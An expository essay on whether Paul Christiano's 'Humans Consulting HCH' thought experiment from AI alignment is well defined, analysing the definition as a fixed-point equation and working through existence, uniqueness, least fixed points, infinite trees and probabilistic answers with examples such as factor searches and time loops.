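# Is HCH well defined? What the definition of "Humans Consulting HCH" leaves open

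## What is HCH, and what would make it well defined?

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a thought experiment about a person who answers questions with the help of copies of herself, each of whom has the same help in turn. It comes from AI alignment, the study of how to get AI systems to do what people want, where it serves as an idealised picture of what someone would conclude if she could think a question through properly. The idea of making the name a recursive acronym, one that appears in its own expansion, came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on alignment.

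*Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018) imagines a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had access to the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, with no stated end. The definition first appeared on 29 January 2016 and again on the forum LessWrong in November 2018.

Christiano writes that HCH is "easy to specify very precisely" and that, for now, he knows no better way to state precisely what "a human's enlightened judgment" is, though he grants that it has plenty of problems. A differently worded copy of *Humans consulting HCH* on the website Arbital contains a slightly less enthusiastic version of the claim: the model is "pretty problematic", but there are few contenders. Precision is a large part of HCH's appeal over looser accounts of the same idea, such as Yudkowsky's coherent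 extrapolated volition (roughly, what people would want if they knew more and thought better), so it matters how much the definition leaves open.

### Considered judgment, the forerunner

Christiano had worked out the idea in more detail before he named it. His essay *Implementing our considered judgment* starts from the fact that the answer to a complicated question depends on the answers to many others. For example, how long a flight takes depends on the weather, congestion at the destination and the crew's competence, which depends on each member's competence, and so on. Ideally, we would have all of those answers before answering the original question.

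He therefore supposes that a person spends a few days on a question Q. She can reason, write programs, run experiments and talk to people, and she can also put any other question Q′ to an oracle. The oracle immediately returns her considered judgment about Q′, which is whatever she would have written at the end of the same process if she had started from Q′.

The essay then specifies that questions and answers are files of at most one gigabyte each on one particular computer. The oracle is a function J that reads a question file and immediately writes an answer file. Christiano holds the person and her environment fixed, so that the same stretch of her life is repeated with only the question and J changed. He writes R[J] for the answers she gives when she can call J, and he regards R[J] as an improved version of J, since she can call J as often as she likes while working. If J = R[J], further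 reflection does not change her views, and J "reflects my considered judgment". HCH is the same idea without most of these details.

### One ordinary run

In the discussion under Christiano's post, Richard Kennaway asked how a chain of people consulting copies of themselves could ever produce anything. If the real Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, a perfect copy of Hugh must do so too, and nobody does any work. Another commenter, Vaniver, agreed that some strategies fail this way. For example, if Hugh passes every question on unchanged, the result is an infinite chain of Hughs who do no work. But other strategies succeed, and Vaniver described one.

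Hugh receives a mathematical conjecture. He cannot prove it, but he sees that he could if he had three lemmas, A, B and C, so he asks the machine about each one separately. The copy of Hugh who receives lemma A cannot prove it either, but he could with three smaller lemmas, Aa, Ab and Ac, so he asks the machine about each of those. The copy who receives Aa proves it. The copy working on A receives that proof, along with a proof, a disproof or a report of failure for each of Ab and Ac. He then either writes up a conclusion about A or asks further questions. Eventually the original Hugh receives responses about A, B and C, and he answers the question about the conjecture.

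Messages in this run travel only up and down the tree, normally when a copy starts work and when he finishes. Copies on separate branches don't know about each other, so thousands of them may prove the same useful lemma. As a precaution, Vaniver also suggested that Hugh could attach to each sub-question a note of how finely he has already divided the problem, or the whole chain of questions above it, in case A turns out to depend on B, B on C, and C on A.

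All of this good behaviour comes from Hugh. The definition includes only the machine and the rule that it gives the answers Hugh would give. It doesn't require him to split questions up or to answer the easy ones unaided, so whether a given run ends depends on how he responds to questions.

### Notation

Let H be the template human, the particular person, in a particular state and setting, whose copies sit at every node of the tree. A policy T is a table that gives an answer, or a probability distribution over answers, for every possible question. Under Christiano's one-gigabyte limit, the table has a finite number of rows, roughly 2 to the power of 8 billion, which is too many to write down, but it is still an ordinary mathematical object.

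The consultation map F takes a policy T and returns another policy, F(T), which lists the answers H gives when she can consult T. T need not be any good. If T is a table of nonsense, F(T) records what H does with a nonsensical helper. (In the earlier essay, J plays the part of T and R the part of F.) The condition that the machine answers as H would, if she had the machine, becomes

T = F(T).

A policy T is a solution, or fixed point, of this equation if, for every question q, the entry T(q) equals the answer H gives to q while consulting T.

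In the lemma example, the equation determines the whole table, starting from the questions that H can settle alone. Suppose a table T has "no idea" as its entry for lemma Aa. H can prove Aa without consulting anything, so F(T) has a proof in that row whatever the rest of T contains. T therefore differs from F(T) and is not a solution. A solution must have the proof in that row. Its entry for lemma A must then match what H writes about A with that proof in front of her, and the entry for the conjecture is determined in the same way.

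The definition of HCH can be read as an equation, in which case any policy T with T = F(T) is HCH, even if no one could arrive at it by consulting. It can also be read as a procedure, in which case HCH is the output of running the tree of consultations, which may not produce any.

Christiano's wording allows both readings. The LessWrong version states the equation in words: the machine imitates a Hugh who has that very machine. The next sentence expands this into a chain of copies, and the one after that names "this process" HCH. The Arbital version is closer to the procedure. The imitated human gets a question-answering machine of her own, the sentence ends in an ellipsis, and nothing in the text identifies her machine with the first one. The choice makes no difference to the conjecture and its lemmas, which may be why it is easy to overlook. But it matters a great deal for the Hugh who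 passes every question on unchanged, because his tree never returns an answer, while every table satisfies his equation, T(q) = T(q).

### Why the description seems to name one thing

A circular definition like HCH's can still be well defined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-wellfounded Set Theory* gives the equation x = ½x + 1, where x appears on both sides but can only be 2. The similar equation x = x + 1 has no solution, and every number is a solution to x = x. A reader therefore can't tell from a definition's circular form alone whether it picks out one thing, nothing, or many things.

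John Wentworth (2024), in *When Are Circular Definitions A Problem?*, suggests a rule of thumb for telling them apart, which is to turn circular definitions into equations and check that none are redundant. With one equation for each unknown, he argues, they will typically have solutions that are at least locally unique. HCH has the right number of equations, since every question brings one unknown entry T(q) and one equation for it. This is some evidence that HCH is well defined, but it doesn't prove it. The rule covers only the typical case, the equations are all redundant for the Hugh who passes questions on, and a locally unique solution may not be the only one, since there could be others farther away.

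Programmers have another reason to feel at ease with HCH. A factorial function that calls itself on a smaller number has a circular definition, but nobody doubts that it names one function, because anyone can run it and get one number. There is a convention for what such definitions mean. Manna and Vuillemin (1972), in *Fixpoint Approach to the Theory of Computation*, followed the logician Dana Scott in proposing that the meaning of a recursive program is its least fixpoint. This is the function that satisfies the program's equation and is defined for the fewest inputs, and every other solution agrees with it on those inputs. Under this convention, a program that only calls itself on the same input means the function with no outputs.

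The convention for interpreting recursive programs always selects a single function, but that function may have gaps. Christiano states no such convention for HCH, though his description resembles a recursive program, which makes it natural to assume that it also defines a single function. Even if he did adopt the convention, the function it selected might not be a policy, because a policy needs an entry for every question. I suspect most readers who find HCH obviously well defined are imagining the tree for a well-behaved example.

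### The defence that HCH is an ideal

Some of the argument about HCH is over whether the tree is a design meant to be built. Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) treats it as a working organisation, "the infinite bureaucracy". A human does a little work and delegates sub-questions to a few AIs, which do the same, until the questions at the bottom of the tree are small enough to answer immediately. Wentworth thinks delegation goes wrong almost everywhere, and he expects recursion to make the problem worse.

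A commenter replied that this was not HCH as they understood it. They saw HCH as an abstract form, like the circle or the integral, and as a definition for use in thought experiments, like AIXI (a mathematical ideal of a rational agent that no computer could run). They said that nobody was ever going to build HCH, and that an AI designed to mimic it could be a single system with no tree inside. Christiano's text supports this reading, since he calls HCH an "inaccessible ideal" and lists trainable variants separately.

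The defence answers the complaint that HCH is impossible to build, but it does not show that HCH is well defined. Mathematicians want a proof that the description of an abstract object fits something. A plane, a centre and a radius determine exactly one circle, but some functions have no Riemann integral, and an indefinite integral is determined only up to an added constant. The commenter's description of HCH as "the fixed point" of a process of delegation assumes that exactly one fixed point exists, which is the point at issue.

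### Four demands, and two that are separate

Someone who asks whether HCH is well defined may want any of these:

1. A solution exists: at least one policy T satisfies T = F(T).
2. There is only one: no two different policies satisfy it.
3. Every parameter has a stated value: how long H has for each question, how often she may consult, how long a message may be, and anything else that affects her answers.
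4. The human is specified: who H is, in what state, in what surroundings and with what instructions.

The traditional test of a definition is whether exactly one thing fits it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Definitions*, defining God as "that than which nothing greater can be thought" is legitimate only if exactly one being fits the description, so the definition cannot be used to prove that God exists. Similarly, describing a machine that gives the answers Hugh would give if he could use that machine does not establish that any table of answers fits the description, or that only one does.

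F depends on the human and the parameters, so both must be fixed before there is a definite equation to solve. If H has a week per question instead of an hour, many of her answers change, which gives a different F and a different equation. Rafael Harth pointed out in a comment on Christiano's post that HCH is a family of schemes, with one parameter for the human and another for the time she has to think. Even if every member of the family had exactly one solution, "HCH's answer" would be ambiguous until someone chose a member. Conversely, an equation with no unstated parameters can still have more than one solution, as x² = 4 does.

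HCH's parameters are vaguer than its forerunner's. The earlier essay specified gigabyte files, a particular computer and a few days of work ("the same two days" a few paragraphs later). The 2016 definition specifies none of these. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky complained of "a lot of free variables" and said he could see no consistent setting of them that made the whole scheme work. He was discussing Christiano's plan for training AI systems, not the definition of HCH, but the definition's unstated time limit likewise lets a defender assume different limits in answer to different objections.

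Read most charitably, the precision claim is about the form of the equation. Once somebody has fixed H, her time and her means of communication, F is determined and the condition on T can be written in one line. This makes the definition more precise than a phrase like "what she would think on reflection". But it does not guarantee that only one policy meets the condition, and Christiano acknowledged in the 2018 discussion that there can be more than one.

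Computability is separate from all four. Every computer program either eventually halts or runs forever, but Alan Turing proved that no program can determine which in every case. Similarly, HCH could have exactly one solution that no computer could find. Christiano points out that anyone who can compute J can also compute R[J] by giving the person her few days. But this applies the map only once, and it does not produce a J that the map leaves unchanged.

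Being well defined is also separate from being correct. *Implementing our considered judgment* gives the example of a four-year-old whose considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than her first reaction, however many copies of herself she could consult. That judgment could still be well defined. An adult does better, but her considered judgment about exactly how much Mars weighs will be inaccurate if she doesn't know enough to work it out and can't find out in the time she has. Christiano doubts that this is a drawback for the use he has in mind, because when a machine queries what it should do, the answer can be to run an experiment.

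## Does the definition have a solution, and only one?

The number of policies that satisfy T = F(T) depends on how H behaves, and very simple habits can give none, one or many. This is easy to see if we assume that H is deterministic, meaning that she asks the same things and writes the same answer whenever she gets the same question and the same replies from the machine. We also assume that there are finitely many possible messages, which Christiano's one-gigabyte limit guarantees.

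### Three habits

Suppose H receives the question "Will your answer to this question be 'yes'?" She wants to be accurate, and she has a machine that gives the answers she would give, so she asks it the same question. Either "yes" or "no" will be accurate if she repeats it, so she repeats whichever one the machine gives. A table with "yes" in that row therefore satisfies the equation, and so does a table with "no". If she would repeat any reply, like the Hugh who passes every question on, then the equation is satisfied with any message in that row.

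If the question is instead "Will your answer to this question be 'no'?", H always writes the opposite of what she reads. If the machine replies "no", her answer is going to be "no", so the accurate answer is "yes". If it replies "yes", the accurate answer is "no". No entry in the row can therefore match. The grandfather paradox has the same form. *Closed Timelike Curves Make Quantum and Classical Computing Equivalent* (Aaronson and Watrous, 2008) studies what computers could do with a path through spacetime that leads back into its own past. On their account, there must be an input x for which f(x) = x, but some deterministic functions f have no such input.

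A single question like this leaves T = F(T) with no solution, because a solution has to be right in every row. Strictly speaking, HCH then does not exist for H, even for questions about lemmas, and even if she deals sensibly with every other question. The obvious repair is to require T = F(T) only for the question of interest, every question H might ask while answering it, every question she might ask while answering those, and so on. Her answers in those rows don't depend on the rest of the table, so the smaller equation makes sense on its own. Christiano doesn't make this repair, but it seems to be in the spirit of his definition.

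The third habit is to ask only smaller questions. In the discussion under Christiano's post, Kennaway suggested that Hugh should never use the machine as a first resort, and should only ask it questions that are "smaller" than his own in some well-ordered sense. More precisely, H's queries are well founded if every question can be given a rank (0, 1, 2 and so on) such that H, while working on a question, only asks questions of lower rank, whatever replies she gets.

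If H's queries are well founded, the equation has exactly one solution. The proof goes up the ranks.

1. A question of rank 0 has nothing below it, so H answers it without consulting the machine. Her answer is the same whatever T contains. Call it A(q). Every solution must have A(q) in that row.
2. Suppose that the rows of every rank below n already have answers A that every solution must share. Take a question q of rank n. H only consults rows of lower rank, so with any solution in front of her she reads the same replies, and being deterministic she writes the same answer. Call this A(q) too. Every solution must have it in row q.
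3. By induction this covers every row. No solution can differ from A, and A is itself a solution, because each of its entries is what H writes when she consults the rows below.

The proof doesn't depend on what H knows or how clever she is. Even a foolish H has exactly one HCH if her queries are well-founded. Intelligence doesn't guarantee a unique solution, because a brilliant H who sometimes asks herself the question she was given may have several HCHs or none.

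Kennaway doubted that this would gain much. He thought Hugh would get the answer he would have reached unaided, only faster. But if every copy has a few days, as in Christiano's earlier essay, the copies in a large tree can together do centuries of work on a question that one person could spend only a few days on. The unique solution therefore need not be the answer H would give alone.

### Why loops cause the trouble

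Under the two assumptions, the tree for a question is infinite exactly when some question recurs beneath itself. H has limited time, so she can ask only finitely many questions at each node, and an infinite tree must therefore contain an endless chain of consultations. Since there are only finitely many possible questions, that chain must repeat one. Conversely, since H is deterministic, a question that recurs beneath itself once will keep recurring forever.

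Ordinary questions can also produce loops like this. *Implementing our considered judgment* describes how H could work out whether White wins from a given chess position. H asks the machine about the position after each possible move, and answers directly when the position is checkmate. By induction, this works perfectly provided that the game cannot return to an earlier position. If it can, Christiano notes, the cycle might get any value, even though the right verdict is a draw.

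For example, suppose that White's only safe move from position A leads to position B, and Black's only safe move from B leads back to A. If the machine's answer for either position is that White wins, H will write that White wins from the other. The equation is satisfied if both rows contain "White wins", and also if both contain "White does not win", but only the second pair is true. H can rule out the false pair by asking instead whether White can force a win within n moves, and lowering n each time. So whether queries are well founded depends on how H words them as well as on the subject.

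The essay's method for long computations has the same weakness. To find the result of a computation C, H advances it by one step to C′ and asks for the result of C′. If C halts, this gives the right result. If C uses at most a gigabyte of memory and never halts, it must return to an earlier state, and then the equation only requires every row on the loop to contain the same answer, which could be anything, such as "The result is 17". A step counter that forces the computation to stop would fix this, and Aaronson and Watrous give their machines such a clock in one of their proofs.

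Without a limit on message length, the definition can lack a solution even if no question ever repeats. Suppose that H, asked for number n in some list, asks for number n + 1 and adds one to the reply. Then T(1) must be one more than T(2), which must be one more than T(3), and so on. No table of whole numbers from zero upwards can satisfy this, because such numbers can't keep decreasing forever. Allowing random answers doesn't fix every such case. *Computability Theory of Closed Timelike Curves* (Aaronson, Bavarian and Gueltrini, 2016) shows that time loops of unlimited size can lack a consistent history even when the history may be probabilistic.

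### Asking for a factor

The equation and the procedure differ most clearly when H uses a loop on purpose. Suppose she is asked for a factor of 15 other than 1 and 15, and she asks the machine the same question. If the reply is 3 or 5, she repeats it. If it is any other number from 2 to 14, she writes the next number, going back to 2 after 14. If it is anything else, she writes 2.

A reply of 2 makes her write 3, a reply of 4 makes her write 5, a reply of 6 makes her write 7, and so on round the circle. She writes the same number she received only when the reply is 3 or 5, so the equation has two solutions in this row, and the definition favours neither. The procedure has no output, because every copy begins by asking the same question and waits for a reply.

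For a factor of 9, with the numbers 2 to 8, the same rule leaves only 3 unchanged. The equation therefore has exactly one solution, 3, which is correct, but the procedure still never halts. For a factor of 7, with the numbers 2 to 6, H always writes a different number from the reply, so there is no solution.

The example is modelled on a time-loop story with which Charlie Steiner opened a post about HCH. In the story, a scene from Yudkowsky's novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Harry wants the two prime factors of 181,429. He plans to read a pair of numbers off a sheet of paper that his future self has sent back, multiply them, copy them out if the product is right, and otherwise write down the next pair. He then sends his own sheet back in time to become the one he read. Harry reasons that the only stable loop is the one where the paper holds the factors. (Even by his own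 rule there are at least two, since 397 × 457 and 457 × 397 would both be stable.)

Computer scientists know the trick well. In the version that Aaronson and Watrous describe, a machine keeps its input x if x solves the problem and otherwise moves on to x + 1, returning to the first candidate after the last. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) gives the same rule as a two-line program and adds that it works only if at least one valid x exists. Aaronson and Watrous stress how strange it is that the answer to an exponentially hard problem appears without anyone putting in exponential effort, merely because nothing else would be consistent. They compare it to someone travelling back in time to dictate Shakespeare's plays to him.

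HCH as an equation is strange in this same way. Each copy of H only checks a number she has received, and none ever looks for a factor of 9. If the number to factor had hundreds of digits, H could still check a reply by multiplication, and the equation would still require a correct factor, even though no copy had worked to find it. Calling such an answer her considered judgment is at least odd.

A careful H can remove the ambiguity without removing the loop. *Computational tameness of classical non-causal models* (Baumeler and Wolf, 2016) shows that deterministic time loops, under a requirement of logical consistency, can efficiently solve exactly the problems in the class UP ∩ coUP, such as factorisation. In these problems, the correct answer always has exactly one proof of a suitable kind. For example, a number has only one complete list of prime factors in ascending order. Suppose H repeats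 the list it receives only if it is this one, and otherwise writes the next list in a fixed cyclic order. The only solution is then "3, 5" for 15 and "7" for 7. Every number has exactly one solution, but the procedure still doesn't halt for any of them.

In *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano also proposes using a loop. He suggests that H could search for the best X, settle on a guess, and then ask the machine "What is the best X?", the same question she is answering. If the reply is better than her guess, she adopts it. He argues that if she has any chance of producing the best X, it will be the fixed point, though he calls the approach dangerous.

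The argument fails if H is deterministic. Suppose there are ten possible plans for getting to the moon, and H unaided always comes up with the fourth best. If the machine replies with any of the four best plans, she adopts it, so all four are solutions. "Best" here means best in H's eyes, so a plan that merely looks superb to her would also be a solution.

### Where the tree halts, every solution agrees

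The two readings of HCH can disagree only on questions for which the procedure has no output. If the tree for a question q halts with answer a, then every solution of the equation has a in row q.

The proof starts with the copies who answer without consulting anyone. Their answers do not depend on T, so every solution must have those answers in the corresponding rows. A copy whose sub-questions were all answered asks the same first sub-question whatever T is, because she has not yet read anything from the machine. By the previous step, every solution contains the answer she received in the tree, so with any solution she reads the same reply, asks the same second sub-question, and so on until she writes the same answer. The tree is finite because it halted, so repeating this argument up the tree proves the result for q.

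This result is more useful than the proof about ranks because it applies to one question at a time. H may fall into loops on other questions without affecting HCH's answers about the conjecture and its lemmas, as long as the conjecture's tree ends. The result does not show that the whole table exists, since a contrary row elsewhere can still rule that out, but the repair of looking at only part of the table solves this problem.

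A unique solution does not guarantee that the tree halts. The request for a factor of 9, for example, has one solution, but its tree never halts. A simpler example is an H who knows that 7 is prime but still asks the machine, waits for its reply, and writes "yes" whatever the reply is. "Yes" is the only solution, but her tree is an endless chain of copies, each waiting for the next to reply.

### Giving the procedure a meaning of its own

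One can apply the least-fixed-point convention for recursive programs to HCH by adding "no answer" to the list of possible entries. A theorem usually named after the logician Stephen Kleene then guarantees that a least fixed point exists.

In principle, the construction is easy. It starts with a table T₀ that has "no answer" in every row. If H consults a row with no answer, she is left waiting and gives no answer either, so T₁ = F(T₀) contains only the answers she gives unaided. T₂ = F(T₁) adds the answers that depend only on those in T₁, and so on. Once a row has an answer, that answer never changes, because it depends only on rows that are already complete. Each round either completes at least one new row or leaves the table unchanged, so with finitely many questions the process stops. The final table satisfies T = F(T), with "no answer" now a permitted entry, and has an answer in exactly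 those rows where the tree halts.

| What H does | Solutions of the equation for that question | Least fixed point |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the question on and repeats the reply | Every message | No answer |
| Asks a yes-or-no question and says the opposite | None | No answer |
| Asks only smaller questions | One | That answer |
| Searches for a factor of 15 in a loop | 3 and 5 | No answer |
| Searches for a factor of 9 in a loop | 3 | No answer |
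| Searches for a factor of 7 in a loop | None | No answer |

HCH as a procedure thus has one meaning for every deterministic H, but it fails to return an answer in the same way for a paradox, for complete indifference between answers, and for a search with one correct result. This failure is also hard to reconcile with Christiano's machine, which is supposed to answer. In the earlier essay, J always replies at once, so H never waits forever. That essay also calls simple recursion a special case of the fixed point, so Christiano clearly had the equation in mind at that stage.

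Someone who prefers the equation has another way to deal with several solutions. Aaronson and Watrous face the same problem, since a time loop may have more than one consistent history. They count a computer as accepting an input only if every consistent history leads to acceptance, and as rejecting it only if every one leads to rejection. If the histories disagree, the computer does neither. (Their histories can be probabilistic, but the idea doesn't depend on that.)

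Under this rule, HCH would have an answer to q if the equation has at least one solution and all solutions agree about q. HCH would answer 3 when asked for a factor of 9, but would have no answer when asked for a factor of 15, because the two solutions disagree. If asked whether 15 has any factor between 2 and 14, H could request one from the machine, check it by division and write "yes". HCH's answer would then be "yes", because both solutions give it. Wherever a solution exists, the rule gives at least as many answers as the procedure. This rule and the least fixed point can therefore give different results for the same H, and Christiano adopts neither.

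### The universal answer

In the 2018 discussion, a commenter called cousin_it argued that the process defining HCH probably has many solutions, or fixed points, and that some might be weird. For example, HCH could return a "universal answer" that brainwashes the person reading it into returning the same answer. Or it could be irrationally convinced that God exists but that nobody can communicate the proof.

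Christiano agreed, which is a substantial concession because the definition's main appeal is its precision. He replied that if the queries aren't well founded, HCH "isn't uniquely defined even once you specify H", and there is a class of solutions. If one of them is bad, he thought someone would have to work to rule it out, and he wouldn't count on a method magically finding the right one.

He had already described the universal answer in *Implementing our considered judgment* as a virus V, an answer that leads H to respond with V to any question she considers. He thought this outcome unlikely, because H can answer some questions directly and probably wouldn't respond to those with a complicated virus. He also doubted that any message has that effect on her. But he acknowledged that harmful answers could spread through a network of related questions without being copied exactly, and that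 loops and brute-force searches made this more plausible.

Christiano's remark about direct questions is stronger than he made it sound. A table full of V is a solution only if H writes V in every row while consulting that table. If she answers even one question, such as 2 + 2, without using the machine, and her answer isn't V, the table is not a solution. A virus could still fill many rows of a solution, but only rows where the procedure never halts or where some copy would write V anyway, because all solutions agree wherever the tree ends.

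H doesn't need to be immune to V if her queries are well founded. Suppose that reading V would certainly make her write it. The copies at the bottom consult nobody, so they never read V. Unless some copy comes up with V on her own, the copies above them read only honest answers, and so on up. Coming up with V would be a mistake on H's part, but it would leave no doubt about what HCH's answer is. Well-founded queries rule out solutions in which every copy who writes V does so only because she read it.

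The God example fits the same pattern. If Hugh asks the machine whether God exists and repeats its answer because he assumes it has thought harder than he has, he has just passed the question on. Both "yes, though the proof can't be put into words" and "no" are then solutions. The answer seems deeply considered only because Hugh trusts it.

Harry's experiment ended in a similar way. The paper from the future read "DO NOT MESS WITH TIME" instead of giving numbers, and Harry, shaken, copied out the same words and sent them back, though his rule didn't cover such a message. F records what H actually does on reading a reply, including replies she never planned for, so the equation may have solutions that her intended rule doesn't.

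### Can H avoid the loops?

In the earlier essay, Christiano's first choice was to have H check for errors as she works. She can record each step she proposes to take and ask whether it might introduce an error, or ask whether reading a given answer would mislead her. He hoped that enough checking would catch every plausible failure, and he mentioned restricting H to well-founded queries as the fallback if it could not. For defining HCH, the fallback is much better, because checks that go through the machine are themselves entries in the table, so a bad solution can contain a reassuring reply to every check. Those replies still have to match what H would write, and a careful H might make that impossible, but nobody has shown that she would.

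The remedies Vaniver offered Kennaway in the same discussion are meant to make the tree end. Splitting the question into parts does not guarantee this, because the parts can lead back to the original question even when each step looks like progress to the copy who takes it.

Passing down the whole stack of earlier questions does work if H adds her own question to the stack every time she consults the machine and never asks anything already on it. If the number of questions is finite, no stack can grow forever, so every tree halts and the equation restricted to these questions has exactly one solution. Kennaway also asked whether the nth Hugh knows that he is the nth Hugh. Every copy starts in the same state, so he knows only if the message includes that information. Without it, the second copy to receive question A must do exactly what the first did.

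With the stack included, however, HCH's answer to A can depend on which questions led to it. "A, asked on the way to the conjecture" and "A, asked on the way to C" are now different messages with separate rows, and H may answer them differently. Many sub-questions are off limits to a copy of H near the bottom of a long stack, so she may fail to answer a question that she could answer if it came without a stack. The stack must also fit inside the message, and H needs a rule for what to do when it no longer fits.

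Vaniver's other suggestion is to report failure. A copy who sees that she would have to go in a circle writes that she could not make progress, and the copy above her tries something else. But a copy who is waiting for a reply doesn't notice the circle, so the stack, or a count of how deep the tree has gone, has to trigger the report. On the equation reading, a report can even appear without any copy originating it. If H passes on her own question and repeats the reply, "I could not make progress" is one more message that satisfies the row.

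All of these are instructions for H. They make HCH unique by choosing a human who behaves in a particular way.

### Does an infinite tree help?

Many descriptions of HCH, including Harth's definition, skip the equation and present HCH as an infinite tree of humans. Adam Shimi's *Epistemology of HCH*, which compares HCH to models of computation such as Turing machines, treats the human as the main obstacle to a formal definition and mentions "the subtleties of infinite recursion" in passing, as something to deal with beforehand. The tree, taken as a completed infinite object, may not settle which solution is meant.

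It does not, because an infinite chain has no bottom from which to work up. All that the tree can require is that each copy's answer should fit the answers from the copies below. Write T₀ for the table of answers that the original H would give, T₁ for the table that her machine contains, T₂ for the table that the copies inside the machine consult, and so on. The tree then amounts to an endless list of conditions:

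T₀ = F(T₁), T₁ = F(T₂), T₂ = F(T₃), …

Any solution of T = F(T) satisfies all of them, because the same table can be used at every level. So the infinite tree doesn't rule out any solution of the equation. Every message is still possible if H passes her question on, and the answer can still be 3 or 5 if the question asks for a factor of 15.

The tree also allows more arrangements of answers. If H always says the opposite, the original can say "yes", the copy below her "no", the next "yes", and so on forever, with each correctly contradicting the copy below. A second arrangement begins with "no". The search for a factor of 7, which has no solution either, has five arrangements on the infinite chain, one for each number from 2 to 6 that the original H might write.

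If H is deterministic and there are finitely many messages, some arrangement always exists. If we start with any table and apply F repeatedly, the sequence must eventually repeat a table, because there are only finitely many, and from then on it cycles. We can then give every level of the tree a table by going through the cycle backwards, over and over.

The infinite tree thus guarantees a solution, but only by dropping the requirement that the machine answer exactly as H would. In the alternating arrangement, the original H answers "yes" to a question and her machine answers "no" to the same question. Christiano's opening description of the machine excludes this arrangement because it makes T₀ and T₁ the same table, but his next sentence, about a Hugh who consults a Hugh who consults a Hugh, allows it. Where the tree halts, both descriptions lead to the same answer, because every arrangement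 must agree with the copies who consult nobody. Where it does not halt, the infinite tree has at least as many solutions as the equation, and cutting it off at a finite depth leaves open what the copies at the bottom should say.

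## Does allowing random answers guarantee a solution?

The infinite tree accommodates an H who always says the opposite only by letting its levels disagree. Probabilities accommodate her too, and they keep the same table at every level. Suppose that each row of T contains a probability distribution over answers, and that the machine replies by drawing from it. For the question "Will your answer to this question be 'no'?", let p be the probability that the machine replies "yes". H writes "yes" exactly when she reads "no", so she writes it with probability 1 − p. The equation becomes

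p = 1 − p,

and its only solution is p = 1/2.

Allowing random answers also gives the search for a factor of 7 a solution. H replaces each number from 2 to 5 with the next one, and 6 with 2, so her probabilities match the machine's only if all five numbers are equally likely. HCH then answers with a random number from 2 to 6, which is useless because none of these numbers is a factor of 7.

These solutions also weaken Christiano's condition that the machine answer exactly as Hugh would. A machine that replies "yes" half the time has the same probabilities as H, but H always writes the opposite of the reply she has just read. The remedy therefore works only if "exactly as Hugh would" means "with the same probabilities as Hugh".

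### Why at least one solution exists

The general argument uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Under this theorem, any continuous function from a closed, bounded, convex region of finite-dimensional space to itself maps at least one point to itself. A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. For a single yes-or-no question, the region is the interval from 0 to 1. The function's graph is then an unbroken curve from the left side of a square to the right side, so it must meet the diagonal, where output equals input.

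Suppose that there are finitely many messages and that H consults the machine at most k times per question.

1. A policy T is then a finite list of numbers between 0 and 1, and the numbers in each row add up to 1. The set of all such lists is closed and bounded. It is also convex, because the average of two policies is a policy.
2. For a question q and an answer a, consider every sequence of replies that H might read while working on q. The probability of each sequence is a product of at most k entries of T, multiplied by the probability of any chance events on H's side. Adding up the cases in which she writes a gives the entry for a in row q of F(T).
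3. This sum is a polynomial in the entries of T. Polynomials are continuous, so F is continuous.
4. H always writes some message, so F(T) is itself a policy. Brouwer's theorem therefore gives at least one T with T = F(T).

If H can consult the machine any number of times, there may be no solution. Suppose she keeps asking it her own question until it replies "yes", and then writes "no". If she stops after k replies of "no" and writes "yes", the probability p of a "yes" must satisfy p = (1 − p)ᵏ. This has a solution for every k, about 0.38 for k = 2 and about 0.03 for k = 100. If she never stops, no value of p works. If p is above zero, she is certain to read "yes" eventually and write "no", which makes p zero. If p is zero, she goes on asking forever and writes nothing. Christiano's definition sets no limit on consultations, but any time limit implies one as long as each consultation takes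 H some minimum time.

The proof also assumes that H learns about T only by reading replies. Suppose instead that the machine displayed the value of p, and that H wrote "no" whenever p was above 1/2 and "yes" otherwise. If p is at most 1/2, she always writes "yes", so p would have to be 1. If p is above 1/2, she always writes "no", so p would have to be 0. No value of p works. Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply here because it covers only continuous functions, and F jumps at 1/2.

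### Asking three times

Brouwer's theorem gives at least one solution, but there may be more. Suppose H puts her own yes-or-no question to the machine three times and writes whichever answer she receives more often. If the replies are independent, the probability of at least two "yes" replies is p³ + 3p²(1 − p), so the equation is

p = 3p² − 2p³.

This rearranges to p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) = 0, which has the solutions 0, 1/2 and 1. Whatever the question, HCH may always answer "yes", always answer "no", or give each answer with equal probability.

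Allowing random answers can even add solutions where there was already more than one. A deterministic table could answer 3 or 5 when asked for a factor of 15. A table that answers 3 with any probability and 5 otherwise is also a solution once random answers are allowed, so there are infinitely many.

It helps if H sometimes knows the answer herself, but perhaps less than one would expect. Say that the right answer is "yes", and that with probability e she sees this and writes "yes" without consulting anything. Otherwise she takes the majority of three replies as before. The equation is now

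p = e + (1 − e)(3p² − 2p³).

One solution is always p = 1. There are two others if e is less than 1/9, and no others if e is greater. With e = 1/10, for example, the solutions are 1/6, 1/3 and 1. This H is right every time she works alone, but the HCH with p = 1/6 answers "no" five times out of six.

The earlier result about trees that halt holds here in a weaker form. If the tree returns "yes" with probability h, every solution gives "yes" a probability of at least h, because the copies in a finished tree would have written the same things under any T. Solutions can differ only in how they divide the probability that the tree never finishes among the possible answers. In this example the tree is certain to finish only if e is at least 2/3, since otherwise each copy consults more than one other on average. If e is between 1/9 and 2/3, the equation has exactly one solution even though the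 tree may run forever.

### Do the copies answer independently?

The equation for the majority vote assumes that the machine makes a fresh draw for each of the three requests. If it makes one draw and repeats it, all three replies are the same and H writes that reply, so she writes "yes" with probability p. The equation becomes p = p, and every value from 0 to 1 is a solution, although H's behaviour hasn't changed.

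Christiano's wording doesn't determine which of these he means. In the earlier essay, J is a function from question files to answer files, which suggests that the same question always gets the same answer. The 2016 definition describes copies of Hugh. Three copies given the same question will agree if his state and surroundings fully determine what he writes, but they may disagree if small accidents in his brain or his room make a difference, unless the copies share those accidents. The definition therefore leaves open whether the copies answer independently, just as it leaves open Hugh's time limit.

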